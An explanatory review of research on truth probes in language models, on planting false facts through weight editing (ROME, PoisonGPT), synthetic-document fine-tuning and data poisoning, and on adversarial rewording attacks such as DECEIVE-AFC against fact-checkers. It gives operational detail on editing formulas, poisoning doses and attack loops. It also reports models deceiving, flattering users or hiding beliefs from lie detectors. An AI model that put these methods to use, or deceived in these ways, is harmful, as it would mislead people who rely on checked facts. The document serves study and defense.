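Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on general facts could also detect whether an answer agreed with a passage in the prompt. This is troubling for fact-checking because a probe might rate a false answer as true when it agrees with a forged page, though the researchers did not test this.

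### Truth or something that goes with it

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that better training data can't fully solve the problem. To train a probe, researchers need statements they can label with confidence, and informed people tend to agree on those already. A probe could learn "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online" and score just as well. Marks and Tegmark accept that their simple statements can't separate truth from common belief. Bao and colleagues think their own probes probably capture an overlap between the two. This would matter most for popular misconceptions, the claims that most need checking.

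Simpler explanations have fared worse, including the idea that probes detect text to which the model assigns high probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B rates France as the most probable country, which makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark trained probes to separate probable from improbable text, using text with no factual content. These probes did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones in data where the probable ending tends to be false, whereas probes trained on statements and their negations did well.

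Probes may also be detecting wording that correlates with truth. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers that saw only the letters and words of each statement, with no access to the model. These classifiers got 97% to 99% right on the number comparisons used by Marks and Tegmark, so a probe's high accuracy within those datasets is weak evidence that it detects truth. But when Garg trained the classifiers on number comparisons and tested them on statements about Spanish translations, they got 49% right, compared with 97% for the published probes. Wording therefore doesn't explain why probes transfer between topics. The probes could still be detecting what people commonly believe, since the true translations are also the accepted ones.

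Models may learn a truth direction because it helps them predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on text in which true statements appeared near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false, because distinguishing the two kinds of text helped it predict what came next. If large models learn the direction in the same way, it may partly track whether a text comes from a reliable kind of source. A mistake in a source that is usually right might then be represented as true.

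A probe also has trouble with claims that the model can't judge to be true or false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a valid probe should abstain on statements that the model could not have learned about in training. The usual probe has only two labels, so it has no equivalent of "not enough evidence".

### Changing an answer by moving the activations

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations, which is called activation steering, and see whether the answer changes.

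Marks and Tegmark first looked for the activations that affect whether Llama 2 judges a statement true. They ran the model on "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and copied its activations, one position and layer at a time, into a run on the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada". Copying the activations at the end of the sentence made the model more likely to answer "TRUE". At those positions, they then added truth directions learned from other topics while the model judged false statements about Spanish translations, and subtracted them while it judged true ones.

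They measured the result with the normalised indirect effect. If d is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), then for false statements

effect = (d after the shift − d for false statements) / (d for true statements − d for false statements)

Suppose d is −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, a gap of 1.2. If the shift raises d for false statements to 0.42, an increase of 1.02, the effect is 1.02/1.2, or 0.85. An effect of 0 means the shift didn't change d, and an effect of 1 means it raised d for false statements to the value for true ones.

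| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements and negations, difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| City statements and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Probable and improbable text, difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from claims about cities changed most of the model's verdicts on claims about Spanish words. The two methods produced probes with similar accuracy but often very different steering effects, so the direction that best predicts whether a claim is true may not be the one that best changes the model's answer. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes the same difference between probe accuracy and steering effect in another 2023 experiment.

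The last row of the table makes it less likely that these shifts change only truth. A direction learned from probable and improbable text also had a large effect, although it was a poor guide to truth in general. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the effect was large because true translations are nearly always more probable than false ones (truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95).

Later results are mixed. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), steering the model Qwen2-7B along a direction learned from correct and incorrect answers changed its score on 617 new questions by 9.1 percentage points, while random directions had no significant effect. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that directions specific to one kind of truth, such as logical or empirical, made a model more confident in correct answers, but a direction that worked for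 every kind made its performance slightly worse. The model may therefore have a general truth signal that it uses little when answering.

An attacker could also use steering. Anyone who hosts a model with public weights can add a vector to its activations while it runs, without retraining it. However, the same vector would push the model towards the same verdict on every claim. To change the answer on one claim without making the model obviously unreliable, the attacker would have to add the vector only when that claim came up.

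### Detecting answers that conflict with the model's representation

To use a probe as a lie detector, a researcher compares its reading with what the model writes. If the probe rates a claim as true but the model's verdict is "refuted", something may have interfered between the internal representation and the verdict. Bürger and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B in role-played scenes, such as one with an estate agent who needs to sell a house with termites. Their probe, trained to separate the general truth direction from the effect of negation, correctly classified 95% of 104 clear lies and honest replies, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression.

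Other kinds of lie are harder to detect. Ying and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B science questions, then repeated them with a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the user's answer. Probes trained on ordinary facts scored about 0.55 on these cases, close to chance. A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying in the study did well, so the information was present in the model, but researchers would have to know which kinds of lie to include in the training data. People who ask a chatbot about a political post often reveal their own view, so this weakness would affect ordinary fact-checking.

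A probe can also fail to distinguish the true answer from the one the model was instructed to give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that this happens when the model always gives the instructed answer in the probe's training data. Adding cases in which the two answers differ solved this on the study's main task. The two also differ when an operator instructs a model to give a false verdict.

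In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hide beliefs that showed up in their written reasoning. Detectors that read activations had worked on models told to lie, and had improved with more capable models, but they did much worse on these 13. A language model that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

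Even a perfect truth probe would miss deception that uses only true statements. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some open models could reliably mislead without saying anything false. The justification for a fact-check verdict can mislead in this way by citing only the accurate figures that favour one side.

How much a probe could help also depends on the attack. An operator's instruction may change the model's verdict without changing its representation of the claim, in which case a probe could detect the mismatch. Further training on a false claim may change the representation too. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tests for this by using truth probes on implanted facts.

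## Planting a false fact in a model's weights

Anyone who can change a model's weights can make it treat a chosen false statement as true. The best current method works well for plausible statements but much less well for those that contradict basic knowledge. After a plausible statement is planted, a truth probe usually rates it as true. Direct questions can miss tampering, because false text in the training data can make a model worse at tasks that depend on a fact even when it still answers direct questions about that fact correctly.

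### Editing one fact with ROME

Early methods calculated a change to the weights instead of training the model further. The best known is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to test where a model stores facts. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters.

Each layer of the model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. Meng and colleagues added random noise to the name of a subject, such as Seattle's Space Needle, so that the model often failed to give the right answer about it. They then restored the original activations one position and layer at a time. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average.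 Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward networks contributed far more to this recovery than attention did, which suggested that they retrieve facts about a subject once the model has processed its name.

A feed-forward network contains two matrices. The first, followed by a simple nonlinear function, turns the token's vector into a new vector, k. The second matrix, W, multiplies k to produce a vector v, which the layer adds to the token's vector. Meng and colleagues treat W as a store of pairs:

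Wk ≈ v

Here k is a key that identifies the subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and v is a value that carries facts about it, such as its being in Paris. To plant a fact, ROME makes W return a different value for one key:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

- W is the matrix before the edit, and W′ is the matrix after it.
- k\* is the subject's key, averaged over several contexts in which the name appears.
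- v\* is the new value. ROME searches for a vector that makes the model give the false answer while changing as little as possible of what it writes about the subject in general.
- C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys that ordinary text produces. Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia. Its inverse, C⁻¹, steers the edit away from directions that other keys use heavily.
- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\* is a single number.
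- Λ is the difference between the new value and the old one, divided by that number.

Multiplying W′ by k\* shows that the edit does what it should, because the number in the denominator cancels:

W′k\* = Wk\* + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\* = Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*

For any other key k, the value changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk. This number is close to zero if k has little in common with k\*, but not if the two keys are similar.

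A small invented example shows both cases. Suppose each key and each value has two numbers, and C is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. The first number in a value stands for Paris and the second for Rome. W has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), so it returns Paris for all three landmarks below. Editing W to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome gives Λ = (−1, 1), and the edited matrix W′ has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0).

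| Subject | Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Louvre | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Arc de Triomphe | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The Louvre stays in Paris, but the Arc de Triomphe ends up halfway to Rome because its key overlaps with the Eiffel Tower's.

In practice this spillover was small. Meng and colleagues tested 7,500 false statements in GPT-2 XL. After the edit, the model rated the false answer as more probable than the true one in every case, and in 96.4% of tests with reworded prompts. For similar subjects whose original answer was still correct, it rated that answer as more probable in 75.4% of tests, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary training on the false sentence lowered that figure to 40.4%.

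ROME changes a fact in only one direction. Editing what follows "The Space Needle is" does not change what follows "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". *But is it really in Rome?* describes later tests on GPT-2 and GPT-J and calls the method more "finicky" than readers might expect. According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), an improved version of ROME avoids a sudden collapse after many edits, but the model still slowly gets worse at other tasks as edits accumulate.

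### PoisonGPT

In *PoisonGPT*, a public demonstration from 2023, Huynh and Hardouin used ROME to edit GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon. They uploaded the altered copy to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, under a name one letter different from EleutherAI's. A developer who downloaded it by mistake would have had a model that seemed normal on other subjects.

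Huynh and Hardouin compared the two models on the ToxiGen benchmark and found that their accuracy differed by only 0.1%. This is weak evidence that the edit was hard to detect, because ToxiGen tests whether a model recognises hateful language, not its knowledge of history. A broad test of factual knowledge might well have missed the edit too, since only one fact had changed, but they reported no such test. Their employer, Mithril Security, was also promoting a tool for proving where a model came from.

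A press report in the AI Incident Database quotes Huynh as calling the model "mostly an educational example with little impact". Huynh also said the company had been in contact with Hugging Face but had not mentioned that it would upload the model. Hugging Face disabled the copy after the company revealed what it had done.

Comparing the files with EleutherAI's originals would have exposed this tampering straight away. But that comparison only shows whether a copy matches the developer's release. Huynh and Hardouin argue more broadly that nobody outside the developer can confirm which data and training process produced the original weights.

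### Training on documents that assume the fact

Synthetic document fine-tuning plants facts more thoroughly than editing does. *Believe It or Not*, published in October 2025, is the most detailed study of it. The process starts with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world where the false statement is true, including background and consequences. A language model then writes thousands of documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers train the target model to predict the text of these documents, the same way it originally learned from web pages.

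In the main experiments, the researchers planted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, using 40,000 documents for each fact mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Generating the documents for one fact cost about $80. The effect usually appeared with 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

When the researchers trained the model on 40,000 paraphrases of the original description instead of varied documents, it repeated the false fact about as often when asked directly, but used it much less in related tasks. Documents that cited well-known institutions worked no better than those that cited invented ones or none. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will discount a false claim that lacks a credible source, at least when the documents all agree.

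The researchers planted 24 false facts in four categories.

| Category | Example | Conflict with what the model learned earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training text ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None |
| Event before it ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Some news reports |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
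| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

### Testing how deeply the fact has taken hold

A model that reasons from a planted fact is a bigger problem than one that only repeats it. The researchers use "belief depth" to mean how closely a model treats a planted fact like one it learned in its original training, and they measured it in several ways.

One group of tests checked whether the model applied the false fact in tasks that didn't mention it. A model trained on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, all of which a hotter oven would affect.

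Other tests challenged the model. In one, the researchers told it that it had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, they asked it to find the error in a text that stated the planted claim. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim in a four-turn conversation with the model.

They compared synthetic document fine-tuning with a system prompt and with AlphaEdit, a newer editing method in the same family as ROME. The system prompt was the best of 20 that a model had written to make the false fact convincing.

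AlphaEdit did badly on nearly everything. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, because editing methods change single associations, while the planted facts were detailed stories that the researchers had to break into one-sentence edits. Making more edits for each fact did not help.

The model given the false fact in its system prompt used it in code and estimates but often abandoned it when challenged. The model trained on documents used the fact in the same tasks and usually defended it, sometimes citing details from the invented background. In tests on Qwen3-32B, reasoning for up to 1,200 tokens had almost no effect on planted facts, and the model rarely changed its position partway through.

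The researchers also applied a truth probe to the altered models, counting a success only if the probe rated the planted statement as true and the original fact as false. Both the system prompt and the training usually achieved this, except when the planted statement was egregiously false. An ordinary probe is therefore an unreliable way to detect tampering, whether it was done through training or the system prompt.

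A stricter probe did better. The researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and trained a probe to separate true statements from false ones, including the planted ones. They tested it on facts left out of its training. It identified most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the training text ended and three of the five about earlier events. An auditor would also need known planted facts to train such a probe. Even where the probe worked, it may have detected something other than falsehood, since the synthetic documents used words for surprise more often than ordinary web text does.

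### Why plausible facts take hold more easily

Before planting each fact, the researchers measured the probability that the unmodified model gave to the false answer. This probability predicted how well the fact would take hold, explaining around 60% of the variation on most tests. A false law of gravity conflicts with much of physics, so a model can recover the true law from many other things it has learned, whereas a claim about a recent event conflicts with little or nothing in its earlier training.

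The results for egregious facts were uneven. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find mistakes in a text. Egregious facts also needed more varied training material. For one such fact, the share of answers that followed it fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers trained the model repeatedly on 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones.

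The results for the most recent events need some caution because training had less to change. The unmodified model already gave answers consistent with many of the false claims, partly because the real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime, had been surprising.

This pattern is bad for fact-checking. People often ask chatbots about claims such as whether a politician said something last month, which are the easiest kind to plant, while few ask whether gravity follows an inverse cube law. Planted facts took hold equally well or better as model size increased, and they took hold readily in the GPT-4.1 family, the most capable models the researchers tested.

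### Putting the false fact in the prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning requires a new training run for each fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to avoid this by training a model once to adopt any fact placed in a marked section of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, putting each document's fact in that section before the document, then tested the model on new facts. One test fact was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. For a related question, they asked the model for the approximate elevation of Canada's capital.

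An answer counted as a success only if it followed the false fact and didn't cite the prompt as the source. On simple questions, the success rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. On estimates and questions about consequences, the model did nearly as well as models trained separately on each fact, except on events after its training text ended, which it tended to attribute to the prompt.

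The trained model held to the false fact less reliably when challenged. In one test, the user asked whether the model was sure, then said that authoritative references stated the opposite. The trained model kept to the false fact more often than the original model did with the same prompt, but less often than models trained separately on each fact. Further training that penalised any mention of the prompt brought it closer to the separately trained models, but it still fell short of them. Because that training rewarded almost exactly what the researchers were measuring, the improvement may partly reflect the model learning not to mention its source.

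Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs that the model represented the fact as false. They used a Jacobian lens to translate activations in the middle layers into words, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". Such words appeared often when the original model processed a false fact, but rarely in the trained model, where the count was about as low as for true facts.

An operator with a model like this could change its answer on a new claim by editing a line of text. This would be as fast as changing the model's instructions, with some of the depth of changing its weights. The evidence so far comes mostly from an 8-billion-parameter model and from test facts written by the same generator, so it's unclear how well the method would work on a leading commercial model. Sutradhar and Roger intend it as a research tool for safety testing, where it can be useful to give a model a false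 picture of its situation.

### Reaching the training data from outside

An outsider can't run any of these procedures on somebody else's model and has to poison its training data instead. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker doesn't need to control a website to do this, because text planted in public discussion areas on other people's pages can end up in training data. Propaganda sites are another possible route. Because developers filter the data they collect, the paper also introduces HalfLife, a method for estimating whether planted text survives collection and filtering.

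Some attacks may need only a small amount of poisoned text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes an attack in which a trigger in the prompt makes the model produce nonsense. It worked with 250 poisoned documents in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and failed with 100. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of that text.

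Planting a false fact probably takes more documents than planting a trigger does. A false capital for France is contradicted by every page that names Paris, while no other training text shows what should follow an obscure trigger. A false claim in a data void would be contradicted less often, so it might need fewer documents, but the experiment with triggers did not test this.

### Correct answers and wrong decisions

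Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation without Triggers*, tested what happens when a model learns false facts that need no trigger. They trained eight models on sentences that gave the wrong capital for some countries, with 1,000 repeated sentences per country. Control models received the same number of sentences with the correct capital. The dose was very heavy, and in two of the smaller models false sentences made up about 35% of the training text.

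The first test compared the probabilities that each model gave to the true and the false capital as the next words of an unfinished sentence. The false capital was more probable in 95.8% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. The models might not name it that often in conversation, because the test compared only two possible answers.

They then used the same models in a game. A board shows eight cities, including the country's real capital and the planted one. The model doesn't see the board, but answers seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is among four named cities. A fixed rule then picks the city that best matches the answers, so the choice can change only if the answers do.

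| Model | Direct test: false capital preferred | Game: false capital chosen, control and poisoned | Game: true capital chosen, control and poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% and 21.3% | 56.5% and 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% and 5.6% | 88.7% and 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 97.2% | 1.8% and 4.9% | 91.4% and 87.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.4% | 2.4% and 6.8% | 84.7% and 79.2% |
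| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% and 2.8% | 95.8% and 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% and 13.4% | 88.1% and 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% and 2.7% | 99.4% and 96.1% |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 95.8% | 2.6% and 6.4% | 84.2% and 78.9% |

The false capital almost always won the direct test, but the share of games in which it was chosen rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The game's design explains part of this gap. Four of the seven questions separate the true capital from the false one, and the false one can win only if at least three of those answers favour it, or two with a tie-break, so an occasional wrong answer does not change the result. The direct test also resembled the training sentences much more closely than the game did, and the models may have learned to complete that kind of sentence without connecting it to other questions about the capital.

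The models also made mistakes that had no obvious connection with the planted answer. Gemma 2 9B chose the true capital 26.4 points less often than its control, but the false capital only 10.3 points more often. In the remaining cases it chose some other city. If some answers are consistent with Paris and others with Berlin, the combination can make the rule select a third card.

A model can also switch to the false answer in a game while still preferring the true one. With 500 false sentences for each country, the smallest Qwen model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but these cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which its choice switched from the true capital to the false one. Training had reduced its preference for the true capital in these cases from 18.4 to 0.15 on a logarithmic scale where 0 is a tie, a change that a test recording only the preferred answer would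 have missed.

### Correcting the fact afterwards

Training a model on the correct facts may not fully repair it. Tian and Rizoiu tried this on a Qwen model. In one version of the experiment, the false sentences had replaced the true ones. After correction, the model preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons but chose it in only 10.8% of games, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. A control model that had never seen the false sentences scored 88.4% after the same correction.

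The corrected model's yes-or-no answers had become close to random. It showed no hidden preference for the false capital, which it chose on only 25 of 825 boards. It did badly even on questions that placed the true and false capitals in the same group, where such a preference makes no difference. Poisoning followed by correction seems to have broken its ability to answer this type of question.

The result depended on how the false sentences had entered the training data. When Tian and Rizoiu added them alongside the true ones, correction left game accuracy at 82.7%, compared with 88.8% before. This version is closer to a real attack, because an attacker who publishes false pages doesn't remove the true ones. Further training on unrelated text was no substitute for correction. In one study, it increased the number of answers that began with the false city from 121 to 146 out of 165.

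### The bushfire posts

Most misinformation combines a number with a story, so it is more complex than a fact about a capital. Tian and Rizoiu therefore also used Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had actually taken legal action, including cautions, against 183 people, and had charged 24 over fires they allegedly lit on purpose.

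The researchers trained a Qwen model on text that included 100 passages from the false posts, or 1.76% of the total. They trained other copies on corrected posts or on neutral text, then asked all of them for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson. After training on the false posts, the model claimed in 15 of 36 answers that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text.

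Only seven of those 15 answers gave the number of arrests as 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133. A search for "183" would have missed more than half of the false claims.

The researchers varied the number and the wording separately to find out which part of the posts was responsible. After training on passages about "arrests for arson", the model made the arrest claim in 58.3% of answers when the passages gave the correct number, 24, and in 66.7% when they gave 183. It never made the claim after training on passages about people facing charges, whichever number they gave. The wording alone was therefore enough to teach the false story. Each condition had only 12 answers, but the wording had the same effect in all three training runs.

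The evidence about numerical decisions is weaker. Tian and Rizoiu asked how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires and checked whether the reply exceeded 50 or 100. As training continued, the copies trained on false posts went from giving the number 183 in 22 of 48 replies to giving it in 3, but their wrong results rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. The copies trained on neutral text were still wrong 68 times, and no copy gave the correct number at the end, so many of the errors had nothing to do with the posts.

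The model answered more accurately from evidence in the prompt than from memory. When the researchers supplied the correct distinction between charges and other legal action, none of the 12 answers they checked repeated the arrest claim, though three still gave a wrong number. A checker with search might therefore avoid repeating a falsehood in its weights, if the search finds accurate pages.

### Poisoned medical data

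A wrong answer to a medical question could affect treatment. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* describes two threats to medical models, malicious prompts and fine-tuning. Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen3.5 9B on a false fact about the spleen, and its score on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 exam questions across many subjects, fell by 8.0 points. A model that received the same training with the true fact lost only 0.2 points less. The drop could have alerted someone to the extra training, but it would not have shown whether the training text was false.

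Scores on single subjects were not much more informative. The anatomy score fell by 15.6 points after training on the false fact about the spleen, but it also fell by 10.4 points after training on false capitals, so a drop in anatomy wouldn't have shown that the false fact was medical.

### What an auditor can learn by asking

An auditor who already suspects a particular claim can learn a good deal by asking the model about it directly, especially with varied wording and free-form answers. Free-form answers matter because they can reveal a problem that is missed by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the true and false facts. In three model families, Tian and Rizoiu found answers that stated the false fact even though the model gave the true one a higher probability. They found no case of the reverse.

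Challenging a model's answer helps an auditor distinguish some kinds of interference. A model that drops a claim under pressure may have been following its instructions, as in the comparison with system prompts in *Believe It or Not*. But if the model defends the claim, the claim may be true or someone may have planted it thoroughly, and the auditor can't tell which from the model's confidence or supporting details.

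A correct answer doesn't rule out tampering. An auditor can also set tasks that depend on the fact without mentioning it, and compare the results with those of a matched model without the suspect training. The comparison is essential because ordinary models also make mistakes on such tasks. Developers can run it more easily than outsiders, who rarely have access to such a model.

A planted fact is hardest to detect when the auditor doesn't know which claim to ask about. *Believe It or Not* tested this by telling altered models that they had recently been trained on something false and asking what it was. The models could seldom identify the planted fact in one reply, but did better when a second model helped them over several turns. They mentioned it about as often when told that the information was true, so they were probably bringing up a topic that training had made prominent rather than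 recognising a falsehood.

Asking the model whether it had any surprising beliefs worked better and often revealed the planted fact. The researchers traced this to the wording of the synthetic documents, which often described the false fact as surprising. The question may therefore fail on a model whose training documents presented the falsehood as ordinary.

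## Rewording a claim so that the fact-checker gets it wrong

An attacker without access to a model's weights may still be able to change its verdict by rewording the claim. When Ou and colleagues tested this on systems that search the web, one system's accuracy fell from 78.7% to 53.7%. Some of the rewordings may have changed what the claims meant, which would make the attack look stronger than it is. Insisting on a false version of a well-known fact in conversation is a weaker attack, because current chatbots rarely change their answer in response.

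### How DECEIVE-AFC works

DECEIVE-AFC, the attack that Ou and colleagues built, changes only the claim's text. The rewording aims to cause three kinds of failure.

- Poor searches: unusual words, indirect names and irrelevant details lead to worse search queries, so the system retrieves pages that don't settle the claim.
- Confused reasoning: complicated sentences, double negatives and true but irrelevant statements make it harder for the model to connect the evidence with the claim.
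- Extra reasoning steps: the claim describes a person or thing instead of naming it, so the system has to work out what the claim is about before checking it.

Each extra step adds a chance of a mistake, and one mistake can make the verdict wrong. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time will get only about 73% of three-step claims right.

One copy of GPT-4o rewords the claim, and a version of GPT-4o with web search stands in for the target system and checks the new wording. Another copy compares the new verdict and justification with the original ones, while smaller models test whether the meaning has changed. The software then stops, refines the wording or tries a different approach, and it runs for at most ten rounds. Extra rounds raised the success rate, but by less and less.

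Ou and colleagues tested the attack on 1,642 real-world claims, about half of them true, so a system that always gave the same verdict would score about 50%. They then used the reworded claims against three research systems, HiSS, LEMMA and DEFAME. For comparison, they tried four kinds of misspelling that Mamta and Cocarascu had tested in *FACTEVAL* (2025).

| System | Accuracy on original claims | Lowest accuracy with misspellings | Accuracy with DECEIVE-AFC | Valid successes |
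|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with search (used for practice) | 90.5% | not tested | 57.4% | 36.6% |
| DEFAME | 78.7% | 70.6% | 53.7% | 31.4% |
| HiSS | 77.5% | 69.1% | 61.9% | 19.5% |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 55.2% | 51.1% | 18.8% |

After the attack, DEFAME and LEMMA did only slightly better than guessing, though LEMMA was not very accurate before it. The comparison with misspellings is uneven because DECEIVE-AFC had up to ten rounds of feedback, while the misspellings were random. Ou and colleagues did not test an ordinary paraphrase, so it's unclear how much their techniques add to one.

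Much of the lost accuracy may have been on true claims. If "positive" claims in the paper are the true ones, its figures imply that the share of true claims GPT-4o with search judged correctly fell from 85% to 40%, while the share of false claims it judged correctly fell from about 96% to 75%. Someone trying to get falsehoods past a checker would benefit only from the drop on false claims.

Successful attacks also changed the justifications more than failed ones did. The new justifications scored 0.47 against the originals after successful attacks and 0.62 after failed ones, on a measure of shared words that runs from 0 to 1. The new justifications still had to be relevant to the claim, so a reader who saw only the new one would have little reason to doubt it. Ou and colleagues suggest, but did not test, training checkers on pairs of original and reworded claims, and checking the search queries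 and sources before the model reaches a verdict.

### Whether the claims kept their meaning

DECEIVE-AFC is less strict about whether a rewording keeps the claim's meaning in its final count than in its search for rewordings. The minimum similarity score drops from 0.85 to 0.7, and a rewording only has to avoid contradicting the original claim.

The looser rule can let through a rewording that drops the false part of a claim. For example, "The Eiffel Tower opened to the public in 1989" is false because the tower opened in 1889. Without the year, the sentence is true, similar to the original and consistent with it. A checker that called it true would be right, but the attack would count as a success unless a human reviewer noticed.

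Ou and colleagues don't report how many successes passed only the looser rule, so readers can't calculate how many changed the claim's meaning. About 13% of the rewordings that changed the verdict failed even the final check, although the software had tested the meaning during the search.

In *AtomEval*, Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that when rewording a false claim changes a fact-checker's verdict, the new wording may no longer make the same claim. They had two language models reword 400 false claims from FEVER in five ways, then split each claim into its basic facts and checked whether the new wording still stated all of them. In the worst case, rewordings that weakened or removed details changed a checker's verdict on 294 of the 375 claims it had originally judged correctly (78.4%), but only one of those 294 rewordings still made the original false claim (0.27% of the 375).

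Changes in meaning are probably a much smaller problem for DECEIVE-AFC, because it checks during the search that rewordings keep the claim's meaning, and it uses human reviewers. But automatic tests of meaning make mistakes. When people checked the rewordings that AtomEval had accepted as valid, they agreed that 81% were valid. If 81% of DECEIVE-AFC's successes against DEFAME were valid, the attack would have caused about 200 extra errors per 1,000 claims instead of 250.

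### Misspellings and casual wording

Earlier attacks made simpler changes. Mamta and Cocarascu tried 16 of them on FEVER claims, including typing errors, repeated words and letters replaced with similar-looking symbols. They gave the models the same evidence before and after each change. Against Mistral 7B, a small open model, writing out contractions in full succeeded 3% of the time, and replacing half the letters with numbers and symbols succeeded 36%. Text that distorted is also hard for people to read. In Ou and colleagues' tests, HiSS often refused to judge it, which is reasonable.

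Training helped against these changes. After Mamta and Cocarascu trained BERT, an older and smaller model, on altered claims, the success rate of the heaviest letter replacement fell from 48% to 17%, while accuracy on normal claims fell by only about one point. Adding altered examples to Mistral's prompt worked less well. It reduced the success rate of letter replacement from 49% to 39% but made several other changes more effective.

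Casual wording affects search more than spelling-based tests suggest. In 2021, Byeongchang Kim and colleagues rewrote formal FEVER claims in a conversational style, and one retriever's recall (the share of the correct documents it found) fell from 90% to 72.2%. This can happen without an attack, since most people write posts casually.

### Persuasive wording

Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, tested whether rhetoric can mislead a checker. They had a language model reword claims from FEVER and from FEVEROUS, a similar dataset with longer claims and evidence from tables. The model used 23 persuasion techniques in six groups, such as appeals to popularity, slogans and deliberately vague wording. The researchers dropped eight techniques that too often changed which verdict was correct, leaving 15 in five groups.

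They measured separately how much rewording harmed the search for evidence and the verdict. To test the verdict, they gave the checker the correct evidence however the claim was worded, so any new error came from how the model compared the claim with that evidence. To test search, they used each reworded claim as a query and measured how much of the correct evidence appeared in the top five results.

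The table shows the accuracy of their main checker, a fine-tuned version of the small model RoBERTa, with the correct evidence.

| Wording of the claim | FEVER | FEVEROUS |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.3% | 89.4% |
| Casual | 90.1% | 87.5% |
| Some words replaced with synonyms | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| Persuasive, technique chosen at random | 76.4% | 72.6% |
| Persuasive, most damaging of 15 versions | 16.4% | 25.0% |

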